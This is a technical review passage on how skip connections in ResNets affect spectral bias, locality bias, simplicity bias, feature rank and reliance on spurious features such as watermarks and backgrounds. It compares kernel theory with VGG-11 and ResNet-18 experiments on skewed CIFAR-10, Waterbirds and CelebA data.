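On CIFAR-10, the plain kernel's accuracy fell from 58.3% with 5 layers to 48.3% with 100. The residual kernel stayed at 58.3% throughout when α was 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, rather than 1 as in an ordinary ResNet. Skip connections prevented the loss of accuracy at great depth but did not improve on the best plain kernel. Real ResNets outperform plain networks, so Belfer and colleagues concluded that the kernel explains only part of their success. They suggested that the difference might be larger in convolutional networks.

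### The same frequency bias in convolutional networks

*On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) analyses plain convolutional networks, and *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks* (Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to networks with skip connections. Both papers treat a picture as a row of d pixels, each a vector of C colour values scaled to length 1. An eigenfunction then has a separate frequency for each pixel, and a frequency of zero means the function ignores that pixel. A small local cue corresponds to a function whose nonzero frequencies all belong to a few neighbouring pixels.

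The effect of a skip connection is easiest to see in the Gaussian process kernel, a simpler relative of the neural tangent kernel that describes a wide network when only its last layer learns. Let t be the list of similarities between two pictures, pixel by pixel. The kernel of a network with L blocks follows from the kernel with one block fewer:

K_L(t) = [K_{L−1}(t) + α² × average of κ(K_{L−1}(shifted t))] / (1 + α²)

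The first term comes from the skip connection, which passes on the shallower network's similarity unchanged. The second comes from the block. Its two convolutions average over neighbouring positions, which is why t appears in shifted form, and κ is a fixed function that describes the effect of the ReLU. With α = 1, each term counts for half. If Bₗ stands for the term from block l and t₁ for the similarity at a single pixel, three blocks give:

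K₃ = ½B₃ + ¼B₂ + ⅛B₁ + ⅛t₁

This is the kernel version of the sum of block outputs. The route that skips every block keeps a share of ⅛.

For the neural tangent kernel, Barzilai and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues lie, apart from constant factors, between two limits:

Π kᵢ^−(C+2) ≤ λ ≤ Π kᵢ^−(C−1+1/d)

The products run over the pixels that the function uses. With three colour values per pixel, a frequency of 2 at one pixel gives a lower limit of 1/32 and an upper limit of about 1/4. Adding a second pixel with the same frequency reduces these limits to 1/1,024 and about 1/16. A convolutional network therefore learns functions fastest when they have low frequencies and use few pixels.

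Geifman and colleagues had found the same limits for plain networks. The limits are so far apart that two kernels could fall within them and still behave differently. Barzilai and colleagues therefore computed eigenvalues numerically and fitted exponents to their decay with frequency.

| Pixels with frequency k | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.25 | −5.3 |
| 2 | −6.8 | −6.84 |
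| 3 | −8.5 | −8.77 |
| 4 | −9.8 | −9.85 |

An exponent of −5.25 means that doubling the frequency divides the eigenvalue by about 38. The two columns are nearly the same, so skip connections barely altered the frequency bias. However, the calculation used the Gaussian process kernel for only four-pixel images and three-layer networks, with one convolution per layer instead of two.

### A stronger preference for nearby pixels

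The constants in front of these powers do differ. Convolutional networks of both kinds have a locality bias, an inductive bias towards functions that depend on a few nearby pixels. It arises because a pixel near the centre of a network's field of view has more paths to the output than one at the edge. In the lower limit for a plain network of depth L, this appears as a factor:

P_L = Π A^min(pᵢ, kᵢ)

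Here pᵢ is the number of paths from pixel i to the output, and A is a constant greater than 1. More paths mean a higher limit, up to the point where the number of paths reaches the frequency. For a residual network, Barzilai and colleagues proved a lower limit with a sum in place of the single factor:

c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + c_L P_L

Each term in the formula corresponds to a plain network of a different depth, from 1 to L. This gives some theoretical support to Veit and colleagues' comparison of a ResNet to an ensemble of networks of different depths. The shallow networks have narrow fields of view, so they raise the limit mainly for functions of central pixels.

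To illustrate the effect, the table gives the number of paths from each pixel to one output through plain layers with filters three pixels wide.

| Depth | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | Centre | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

At depth 3, the middle three pixels have 19 of the 27 paths, or 70%. Converting each row to percentages and averaging the three rows raises their share to 83%, while the share of the two outermost pixels falls from 7.4% to 2.5%. This illustration simplifies the theorem. The theorem's blocks contain two convolutions, so the paths spread faster. The counts also appear as exponents, and the weights c₁ to c_L need not be equal.

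The preference for the centre applies to the output at a single position. When a network combines all positions at the end, as image classifiers do, the eigenvalues become averages over every shift of the picture. The network then favours functions of pixels that are close to one another anywhere in the picture, so a watermark in a corner also counts as local. Geifman and colleagues found this preference in real plain networks of moderate width, which learned functions of two adjacent pixels in fewer steps than functions of two separated pixels.

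Barzilai and colleagues also trained networks of depth 8 on CIFAR-10, with and without skip connections, and measured how strongly each input pixel affected the output at one position. The influence was more concentrated at the centre in the residual network, as in the corresponding kernel. They rescaled each influence map to run from 0 to 1, so the result describes the shape of the influence, not its total strength. This concentration agrees with the estimate from Luo and colleagues' formula that the most common paths in a ResNet use a smaller area than the longest path. CIFAR-10 contains no planted cue, so the experiment did not test whether the residual network relied more on local spurious features.

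### When the blocks contribute too little

The balance between the skip connection and the block also matters. Barzilai and colleagues considered networks in which α shrinks with depth as L^−γ, where 0.5 < γ ≤ 1. As the number of blocks grows, the kernel approaches t₁, the similarity at a single pixel. This is the kernel of a one-layer linear network.

Each block can change the Gaussian process kernel, which ranges from −1 to 1, by at most α²/(1 + α²). With 100 blocks and α = 1/100, the changes total less than 0.01. If the network ends by averaging over positions, the limiting kernel compares only the average colours of two pictures. Such a network could recognise a blue background but not a bird or the shape of a watermark.

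Belfer and colleagues had found a less extreme limit for fully connected networks, in which the kernel approaches that of a two-layer network. Barzilai and colleagues attributed the difference to the last layer, which Belfer and colleagues had kept fixed. Barzilai and colleagues recommend α = 1 for convolutional networks, as in the original ResNet. But Belfer and colleagues cite an argument that small initial weights or normalisation layers make α shrink with depth in practice, so a real ResNet may be closer to the linear limit than its formula implies.

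### Smaller differences in learning speed

Skip connections could also help a network learn difficult features. The condition number of a kernel is its largest eigenvalue on the training images divided by its smallest, which gives the ratio of the fastest learning speed to the slowest. Barzilai and colleagues showed that an approximate lower bound on the condition number is smaller for residual networks than for plain ones, except at the shallowest depths. The condition numbers they computed followed the same pattern.

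The cause is that every ReLU layer makes different pictures look more alike to the kernel. Two pictures with a similarity of 0 at every pixel have a similarity of 0.32 after one plain layer and 0.49 after two. With skip connections and α = 1, the figures are 0.16 and 0.28, because half of each new value comes from the layer before. For n pictures that all have similarity b to one another, the condition number is:

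1 + nb / (1 − b)

With 100 such pictures and two layers, it is about 99 for the plain network and 40 for the residual one.

In this example, the largest eigenvalue belongs to the function that gives every picture the same score, and all the other eigenvalues are equal. Skip connections therefore speed up learning of everything that distinguishes one picture from another, whether spurious or core. So the example does not show that slow core features lag less behind fast spurious ones in a ResNet.

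### A prediction for spurious features

The theory could be tested by training two networks, identical except that one has skip connections, on the same skewed data. If the spurious feature occupies a few neighbouring pixels and the core feature depends on how distant parts of the picture fit together, the network with skip connections should rely more on the spurious feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov's watermark skew is close to this case. If the spurious feature depends on the layout of the whole scene, the theory gives no reason to expect that skip connections generally increase reliance on it, since frequency bias is nearly the same in both networks.

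The background in Waterbirds falls between these cases. Water fills much of the picture, but the network can also detect it from small patches, so locality bias may still favour it. Core features can be local too. A duck's bill takes up few pixels, so a stronger locality bias would make both the bill and the watermark easier to learn.

The theorem does not prove this prediction. Its result about locality gives only a lower bound on the eigenvalues, so a plain network's eigenvalues for local functions could lie well above their own bound and match those of the residual network. The numerical exponents do not rule this out, because they describe how fast the eigenvalues shrink, not how large they are.

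The analysis also assumes that every pixel varies independently and evenly over its possible values. But neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and the pictures in Waterbirds cluster by background, according to the 2026 eigenfunction paper. A different data distribution would change both the eigenfunctions and their eigenvalues. The theorem's networks also lack ResNet-18's batch normalisation, pooling and projections.

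Infinite width is another idealisation. It keeps the kernel constant, whereas a real network's kernel can change as its layers learn new features. Belfer and colleagues say the relevance of such models to real networks is debated, while Barzilai and colleagues cite evidence that the kernels predict the behaviour of finite networks well.

Finally, the theorem describes how quickly a network can learn a function and does not model spurious features. Its eigenvalues don't depend on the labels, so they don't reflect how well a feature predicts the class. A watermark that matches the class in 99% of pictures is much more useful to a network than one that matches in 60%, even though the local pattern to detect is the same.

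## Simple features, depth and residual connections

Kernel theory describes infinitely wide networks. Researchers have also studied simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards simple functions, in networks of ordinary size. They measure simplicity in several ways, and skip connections seem to make a network simpler by one measure and less simple by another.

### When the simplest solution uses the wrong feature

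Simplicity bias usually helps because many functions fit any given training set, and most of them behave erratically elsewhere. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) built a network with no preference for low frequencies over high ones and trained it to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels. It reproduced those pixels exactly, but its predictions for the rest looked random. A ReLU network trained on the same pixels filled in the missing ones smoothly.

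The same preference causes problems when a simple function of a spurious feature already fits the training data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a fully connected ReLU network on the combined pictures. Both halves predicted the label in training. On test pictures where only the photograph predicted it, the network scored about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, so it had learned the digits and ignored the photographs. Classifying the digits takes a simpler function than classifying the photographs, and once a network can do it reliably, the remaining training error is too small for it to learn much else.

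This explanation needs a measure of simplicity that is independent of reliance on spurious features. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that some earlier work measured simplicity bias by the difference in accuracy between spurious and core features. By that measure, simplicity bias leads to reliance on spurious features by definition. Independent measures include how rapidly a function's output varies and how many separate directions a network's features occupy.

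### Two features of different strength

Hermann and colleagues created artificial data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label y of −1 or +1, a spurious feature z_s and a core feature z_c:

z_s = μ_s y + noise

z_c = μ_c y + noise

The two noise terms each have a variance of 1 and are correlated at 0.6. The size of μ sets the predictivity, so that 1.28 gives 0.9 and 1.04 gives 0.85. To produce the input x, a list of 100 numbers, the researchers multiplied each feature by a random direction w and a strength α, then added the results:

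x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

The ratio α_s/α_c is the relative availability of the spurious feature. Even at a ratio of 64, a weighted sum of the 100 numbers can recover either feature exactly, so the core feature can always be learned.

After training, the researchers gave each network 900 probes that covered the possible combinations of z_s and z_c evenly. With ŷ equal to 1 for a positive answer and 0 for a negative one, they computed:

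reliance = (2/n) × (|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|)

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier

Here n is the number of probes. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has a reliance of +1, and one that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1.

The two features point to different answers on half of the probes. If a classifier follows the spurious feature on a share p of these conflicting probes, and gives the answer both features point to on the rest, its reliance is 2p − 1. When the predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9, the best possible classifier follows the spurious feature on about 16% of the conflicting probes, for a reliance of −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.53, as one network in the paper had, would in this setting have a reliance of −0.14 and follow the spurious feature on about 43% of the conflicting probes. It would still follow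 the core feature more often, but would give the spurious one far more weight than the evidence justifies.

The standard network in these experiments was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 ReLU units. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it relied more on the feature that was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, it relied more on the spurious feature even though the core feature was more predictive.

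With a single hidden layer, linear networks were relatively unbiased, while ReLU and tanh networks were biased. (Tanh is a smooth activation function whose output lies between −1 and 1.) Both nonlinear kinds also had a larger bias than the linear one in two-layer networks with an availability ratio of 32 and equal predictivities.

Hermann and colleagues also varied the size of the network, keeping the availability ratio at 64 and the predictivities at 0.85 and 0.9, and found that deeper ReLU networks had a larger bias. These networks had no skip connections, so a deeper plain network can rely more on a spurious feature even though a signal has more layers to pass through.

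In these data, the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature but no simpler, since a weighted sum can extract either. A separate experiment came closer to testing the effect of simplicity. The researchers made the two features equally strong and hid the core feature behind one or more layers of a random tanh network. The trained networks preferred the feature that was easier to recover.

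### Larger objects and clearer backgrounds

In pictures, the natural counterpart of a feature's strength is the area it covers. In the ResNet-18 test with coloured circles and squares, Hermann and colleagues enlarged a 400-pixel circle up to five times. Even the largest circle filled only about 4% of the picture. When both colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle's colour grew with the circle's size.

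They then trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 0.99 and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell sharply, and much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background and turning the background grey each raised this accuracy. Blurring the background also raised it, which suggests that the network relied partly on fine detail.

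These experiments show that ResNet-18 over-relies on large, clear features, but they include no plain network for comparison. The fully connected networks, which have no skip connections, showed the same tendency.

### Why a ReLU network favours the stronger feature

Hermann and colleagues also derived the preference from the neural tangent kernel of a wide two-layer network. They asked how much the network's prediction function changes when one feature is made slightly stronger or weaker. Call this sensitivity ζ. In a linear network, the sensitivities to the two features are always equal in size. In a ReLU network, they differ by:

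|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = positive factor × (α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²)

The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of strength and class separation. If the spurious feature has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the core feature's class separation is about 1.2 times as large (1.28/1.04), so the spurious feature has the larger product once it is more than about 1.2 times as strong as the core feature.

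The formula gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative, so it could be small. The proof also uses an approximation to the ReLU kernel and assumes that examples of the same class hardly vary. The 2026 eigenfunction paper found a lasting imbalance even in linear networks, but that imbalance came from variation within clusters, which this proof treats as negligible.

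### A proof for a network without skip connections

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed the full training of a two-layer ReLU network without assuming a constant kernel. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method of adjusting weights after each small batch of examples.

Each input in their task is a list of d numbers, all either −1 or +1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as XOR (exclusive or). The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

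The first number alone says nothing about the label, and neither does the second. Their average product with the label is 0:

average of y × x₁ = 0

average of y × x₃ = 1 − 2λ

With λ = 0.1, the second average is 0.8. Weight on x₃ therefore helps a unit in the network immediately. Weight on x₁ helps only if the unit also has suitable weight on x₂, so XOR takes longer to learn.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the weights on the spurious feature grow exponentially at first. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, so they produce little training signal, which suppresses learning of the XOR rule. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. This happens even though the network sees enough examples to have learned XOR if the spurious feature had been absent.

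The final result requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so the correlation must be more extreme than the 95% in Waterbirds. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that when λ stays constant, the network eventually learns XOR as well. The network retains the spurious feature, and separate groups of units come to handle the two rules.

The case against skip connections relied on the same process, in which an easy cue reduces the error before the network has learned the core feature. The proof shows that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer and no skip connections, so skip connections are not necessary for shortcut learning. Because the proof covers only two-layer networks, it doesn't settle whether skip connections make shortcut learning worse in deep networks, for example by keeping an easy cue available for longer.

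### The complexity of random networks

*Neural Redshift* examines skip connections. Teney and colleagues studied what kind of function a network computes before training, when its weights are random. They used small fully connected networks with two input numbers and one output number. They evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs and drew the outputs as a greyscale image, which is smooth if the function is simple and busy if it is complex.

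Their main measure splits the image into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

complexity = Σ |f̃(k)| × |k| / Σ |f̃(k)|

Here f̃(k) is the size of the wave with frequency k. If a function has a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 at frequency 5, its complexity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2. A single wave at frequency 2 would get the same score, so different functions can have the same complexity. The second measure replaces the waves with polynomials of increasing order. The third compresses the list of outputs and counts the distinct patterns used to do so. The three measures agreed closely.

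Teney and colleagues found that networks with ReLUs computed simple functions at every depth and weight size they tried. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Adding skip connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation, regardless of depth. They attribute the extra complexity to stacked nonlinear steps, which skip connections let the signal bypass.

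This finding matters less for VGG and ResNet because both use ReLUs. A random ReLU network is already simple at any depth, so skip connections have little complexity to remove. Consistent with this, Barzilai and colleagues calculated almost the same frequency bias for plain and residual ReLU networks. However, *Neural Redshift* used fully connected random networks, so its results don't cover locality bias, the preference for nearby pixels that skip connections may strengthen in convolutional networks.

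The complexity of a network's function before training also predicted its complexity afterwards. Some ReLU networks started from weights that encoded a complicated pattern and were then trained on a simpler one. With enough training, the complicated pattern disappeared. The preference for simple patterns therefore seems to depend more on the architecture than on the starting weights.

### The grey bar and the digit

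To connect complexity with shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues placed a uniform grey bar beside images of handwritten digits. The network had to predict a number proportional to the digit. The shade of the bar also indicated the answer, except in 3% of training images, where it was random. At test time, the researchers randomised either the bar or the digit to see which the network used.

They trained two-layer networks with different activation functions φ, and multiplied the input to each activation by a constant α:

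output of a layer = φ(α(Wx + b))

With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, a larger α made the untrained network more complex. Networks with a small α relied on the bar. Raising α to an intermediate value made networks better at recognizing the digit, but raising it further made them worse. A bias toward more complex functions can therefore reduce reliance on a simple spurious feature, but too strong a bias prevents the network from learning the core feature well.

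None of these networks had skip connections. The argument that skip connections increase shortcut learning combines two findings. Skip connections lower complexity in random networks, and lower complexity is associated with more reliance on the bar in trained networks. The inference is reasonable, but the second finding came from changing the activation functions and their scale. Adding skip connections also changes how well a deep network trains, which could affect how it learns the digit.

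In the 2025 follow-up, Teney and colleagues used a computer search to design activation functions, each defined by about 50 adjustable points. For the pictures that combined digits and photographs, they produced one function that steered the network towards the digit and another that steered it towards the photograph. The search needed validation pictures in which only the desired half predicted the label, so the researchers had to know which feature was the core one. With enough training, the effect faded and the networks again relied mainly on the digits.

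On ordinary image classification, the best functions the search found performed about as well as ReLU, and some closely resembled smooth versions of it. Reducing simplicity bias in general would therefore be a poor remedy for spurious features, because the bias suits most image tasks. The follow-up also used fully connected networks and did not test skip connections.

### Features with higher rank

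By another measure, skip connections make a network less simple. The rank of a set of features is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If a network has 512 features but they all rise and fall together, the rank is 1. In practice, tiny variations make almost every rank look high, so researchers use the effective rank, which gives little weight to weak directions. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength, then:

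effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) measured the effective rank of the last features before the classifier. (It left out the exponential, which does not change the order of the results.) Deeper plain networks had a lower effective rank, both before and after training. The pattern held for seven kinds of network, one linear and six with different activation functions, and for several training methods, including a search that kept the best of 100,000 random networks.

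Low rank can improve accuracy. Huh and colleagues replaced each layer of a small convolutional network with four linear layers in a row, which lowers the rank without changing which functions the network can compute. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, rose from 57.0% to 63.5%. But ordinary test accuracy cannot show whether the remaining directions hold core or spurious features.

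According to Zhang and colleagues, Huh's group observed that the rank did not contract in the same way when residual networks were made deeper. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, weaker skip connections tended to go with lower effective rank early in training, but the relationship became less clear later.

*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) found a similar contrast between VGG-19 and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Only ResNet-18's final features had full rank, and the strongest direction accounted for much more of the variation in VGG-19's. Yao attributes the difference to skip connections, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate that effect. Rank did not reliably predict accuracy either. Among networks of the same design, those with slightly lower rank did better on new images, yet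 full-rank ResNet-18 recognised cats more accurately than VGG-19 (91.5% compared with about 87%).

Some theoretical work points the other way. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) finds that very deep ResNets, with suitable settings, still favour functions of low bottleneck rank. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number of values to which a function could reduce its input and still compute its output. This result doesn't directly contradict the measurements, because a network can have a low bottleneck rank and still spread its final features over many directions.

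### A simple function can have high rank

Frequency and rank measure different kinds of complexity. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is as simple as possible in frequency because its output changes at a constant rate. But it has the highest possible rank because it preserves every direction in the input. The function sin(50x₁) has a high frequency because it varies rapidly, but its rank is 1 because it depends on only one direction.

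A skip connection adds an unchanged copy of a block's input to the block's output. Suppose a network starts with two equally strong features, and each layer keeps the first at full strength and halves the second. After ten plain layers, the second feature is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, times as strong as the first. With skip connections, each block multiplies the first feature by 1 + β and the second by 1 + 0.5β, where β is the weight on the block's output.

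| Ten layers or blocks | Relative strength of second feature | Effective rank, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| Skip connections, β = 1 | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| Skip connections, β = 1/√10 | 0.28 | 1.69 |

All three networks in this example are linear, so they are equally simple in frequency. Only their ranks differ.

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) found the same effect in untrained nonlinear networks with 48 blocks of the kind used in transformers. Everett measured the rank of the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes. Without skip connections, the rank collapsed with depth. With a skip connection on every fourth block, the rank fell over the blocks in between and recovered at each skip connection.

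Everett also split the Jacobian into paths, as Veit and colleagues had done for the network's output. Most of the Jacobian's strength came from short paths, which pass through few blocks. A smaller β preserved more rank but increased the share from even shorter paths, so the network acted more like a collection of shallow networks. Short paths contain few nonlinear steps, which is also why *Neural Redshift* found low complexity in networks with skip connections. Skip connections can therefore produce both simple functions and high-rank features.

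If skip connections make the learned function simpler, they should favour a simple spurious cue such as a grey bar, but if they preserve more directions, a weaker core feature is more likely to reach the classifier alongside a stronger spurious one. Loss of rank might help to explain why greater depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' plain networks, since each additional layer could further suppress the weaker feature. In that case, skip connections would reduce the bias in deep networks. Repeating the experiment with matched pairs at several depths would test this.

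## VGG and ResNet trained on the same planted cues

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained VGG and ResNet on the same skewed data, but did not compare networks that differ only in their skip connections. VGG-11, which has no skip connections, had larger losses than ResNet, which goes against the simple claim that skip connections increase reliance on spurious features.

### Three skews at two frequencies

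The planted cues are the watermark on CIFAR-10 pictures, the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. Tsoy and Konstantinov blended the watermark, a small handwritten digit, into the pictures at either weak or strong strength. The watermark covers one corner, the background fills much of the picture, and the signs of gender are spread over the face and hair.

The paper calls a skew "rare" when it affects 15 in 16 training pictures and "common" when it affects 127 in 128, so even the rare skew is a strong correlation. The rare skew leaves about 3,125 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures unaffected, and the common skew leaves about 390.

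The paper compares four architectures: VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T (a more recent convolutional network) and DeiT-Ti (a small transformer for images). Only VGG-11 lacks skip connections. The researchers ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. In the main experiments, they took networks with weights learned on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or Waterbirds, or two through CelebA. They used the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay for VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

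### VGG usually loses more

The table gives the percentage of clean test pictures that each network got wrong after fine-tuning with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. The excess is in percentage points.

| Skew | VGG-11 clean | VGG-11 skewed | VGG-11 excess | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 skewed | ResNet-18 excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak watermark, common | 6.9 | 29.2 | 22.3 | 4.1 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
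| Strong watermark, common | 7.2 | 52.4 | 45.2 | 4.3 | 25.3 | 21.0 |
| Waterbirds, common | 2.5 | 25.3 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 16.1 |
| CelebA, common | 6.0 | 21.3 | 15.3 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Weak watermark, rare | 6.9 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Strong watermark, rare | 7.2 | 26.3 | 19.1 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Waterbirds, rare | 2.5 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| CelebA, rare | 6.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 5.4 |

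VGG-11 had the larger excess in seven of the eight rows. With the strong watermark and the common skew, VGG-11 misclassified more than half of the clean pictures, compared with a quarter for ResNet-18. On CelebA with the rare skew, ResNet-18's excess was 0.4 points larger, but that difference is too small to mean much because the skewed errors in that row each have a standard error of 0.3 points.

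On CelebA with the common skew, the four networks differed little, with excesses between 13.5 and 15.3 points. With the strong watermark, the excess ranged from 9.7 points for ConvNeXt-T to 45.2 for VGG-11. If skip connections consistently increased or reduced reliance, their effect should not depend this much on the cue.

### The same networks without pretraining

The appendix repeats the experiments with networks trained from scratch. The next table shows the results for AdamW and the common skew.

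| Skew | VGG-11 clean error | VGG-11 excess | ResNet-18 clean error | ResNet-18 excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak watermark | 6.7 | 39.4 | 6.7 | 28.4 |
| Strong watermark | 7.0 | 50.5 | 7.0 | 41.4 |
| Waterbirds | 4.9 | 30.3 | 7.1 | 29.6 |
| CelebA | 6.3 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 15.1 |

On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 and the ResNet were equally accurate after clean training, and neither was pretrained. The watermark still reduced VGG-11's accuracy by 9 to 11 points more than the ResNet's. Training with SGD gave gaps of 8 and 10 points, so the result does not depend on the optimiser.

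The gap between the networks is much smaller without pretraining, though. For the strong watermark, it was 9 points without pretraining and 24 with it. Pretraining cut ResNet-18's excess roughly in half, from 41.4 to 21.0 points, but cut VGG-11's by only about a tenth. Most of the fine-tuned gap on the strong watermark therefore comes from ResNet-18 gaining more from its ImageNet weights than VGG-11 did.

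VGG-11 had no disadvantage on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds, the networks were within a point of each other at both skew frequencies and with both optimisers. On CelebA, ResNet-18 did slightly worse, most clearly with SGD and the common skew, where its excess was 15.7 points compared with 13.6 for VGG-11. The standard errors there are 0.4 points or less, so the small advantage of the network without skip connections is real.

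### The watermark and locality bias

After fine-tuning with the common skew, VGG-11's excess was larger than ResNet-18's by 24 points on the strong watermark (the most local cue), 7 on the background and 2 on CelebA. Kernel theory had suggested that skip connections strengthen locality bias, in which case a residual network should rely more, not less, than a plain one on a cue confined to a small area.

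The watermark is a less direct test of the theory than it seems. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and Tsoy and Konstantinov enlarged them sevenfold, to 224. ResNet-18's most direct path, which skips every residual block, depends on patches 11 pixels wide, or less than two pixels of the original picture. This path might detect a bright spot in the corner but could not tell a 3 from an 8. The network has to process the watermark further to use it, so the cue is not simple, even though it is local compared with the whole picture.

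ResNet-18 did not lose more than VGG-11 on Waterbirds either, even though the background suits the direct path better. Its excess was smaller than VGG-11's after fine-tuning and about the same after training from scratch.

### Hybrids of clean and skewed networks

Excess clean error is a single number for a whole network. To find out which layers contribute to it, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six segments, numbered 0 to 5. (They call these blocks, but a segment can contain several residual blocks.) Segment 0 is the first layer and segment 5 is the last. In ResNet-18, segments 1 to 4 are the four stages, each with two residual blocks.

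The researchers trained a clean network, a skewed network, and hybrids. To build each hybrid, they took some segments from the clean or the skewed network and trained the rest on the opposite kind of data. This separates two ways skewed training can do harm.

Spurious feature encoding is the part a segment plays in building the spurious feature. To measure it for a set of segments S, the hybrid uses S from the clean network, and its other segments learn from skewed data. If E is the error on clean test pictures, then:

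encoding(S) = (E_skewed − E_hybrid) / (E_skewed − E_clean)

The denominator is the excess clean error, so a score of 100% means that keeping S clean prevents all of that excess, even though the rest of the network trains on skewed data.

Core feature forgetting is the loss of features that would have worked on clean pictures. Here the hybrid uses S from the skewed network, and its other segments learn from clean data:

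forgetting(S) = (E_hybrid − E_clean) / (E_skewed − E_clean)

A high score means that S has lost something the other segments can't make up for, even with clean data to learn from.

For example, suppose the clean network has an error of 5% and the skewed network 25%. If a hybrid with clean segments 0 to 2 has an error of 17%, those segments have an encoding score of (25 − 17) / 20 = 40%. If a hybrid with skewed segments 0 to 2 has an error of 6%, their forgetting score is (6 − 5) / 20 = 5%.

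The scores for single segments do not add up to 100%, because segments affect one another. On the strong watermark with the common skew, ResNet-18's six encoding scores add up to 144%. A score can also be negative. When VGG-11 kept a clean segment 4 while the rest trained on skewed CelebA portraits, its error was 32.5%, compared with 21.3% for the fully skewed network, which gives an encoding score of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean segment was poorly suited to the spurious feature, so the surrounding layers mixed core and spurious features and damaged the core ones.

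To avoid part of this problem, the researchers also measured the segments cumulatively, starting with segment 0, then 0 and 1, then 0 to 2, and so on. Each segment's contribution is how much it raises the running total, and these contributions add up to 100%.

The encoding score measures what a segment learns from skewed data, not what passes through it. An edge detector trained on clean pictures also responds to the strokes of a handwritten digit, so a segment can pass a watermark on to later layers and still have an encoding score of zero.

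The researchers also tested hybrids trained with the common skew on pictures that all had the matching strong watermark, so that using the watermark would lower the error. The clean ResNet-18 had an error of 4.2%. A hybrid with clean segments 0 to 3 had an error of 1.3%, so its last two segments had learned to use the watermark from features that the earlier segments developed without it. VGG-11's error fell in the same way, from 7.2% to 2.4%. Information about the watermark therefore passed through four clean segments both in ResNet-18, which has skip connections, and in VGG-11, which doesn't.

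When only the last layer trained on skewed data, the error stayed at 4.2% for ResNet-18 and 7.2% for VGG-11. ResNet-18's skip connections alone did not bring the watermark to the classifier in a form it learned to use. At least one earlier segment also had to adapt.

### Where each network encodes the cue

If skip connections gave the classifier easier access to simple features, ResNet-18 might encode a spurious feature in earlier segments than VGG-11 does. The table shows the initial segments' share of the encoding, with AdamW and the common skew.

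| Training and skew | ResNet-18, segments 0–2 | VGG-11, segments 0–2 | ResNet-18, segments 0–3 | VGG-11, segments 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, strong watermark | 39% | 19% | 85% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned, Waterbirds | 37% | 33% | 65% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned, CelebA | 7% | 13% | 30% | 40% |
| From scratch, strong watermark | 18% | 17% | 67% | 48% |
| From scratch, Waterbirds | 46% | 56% | 73% | 84% |
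| From scratch, CelebA | 11% | 9% | 38% | 27% |

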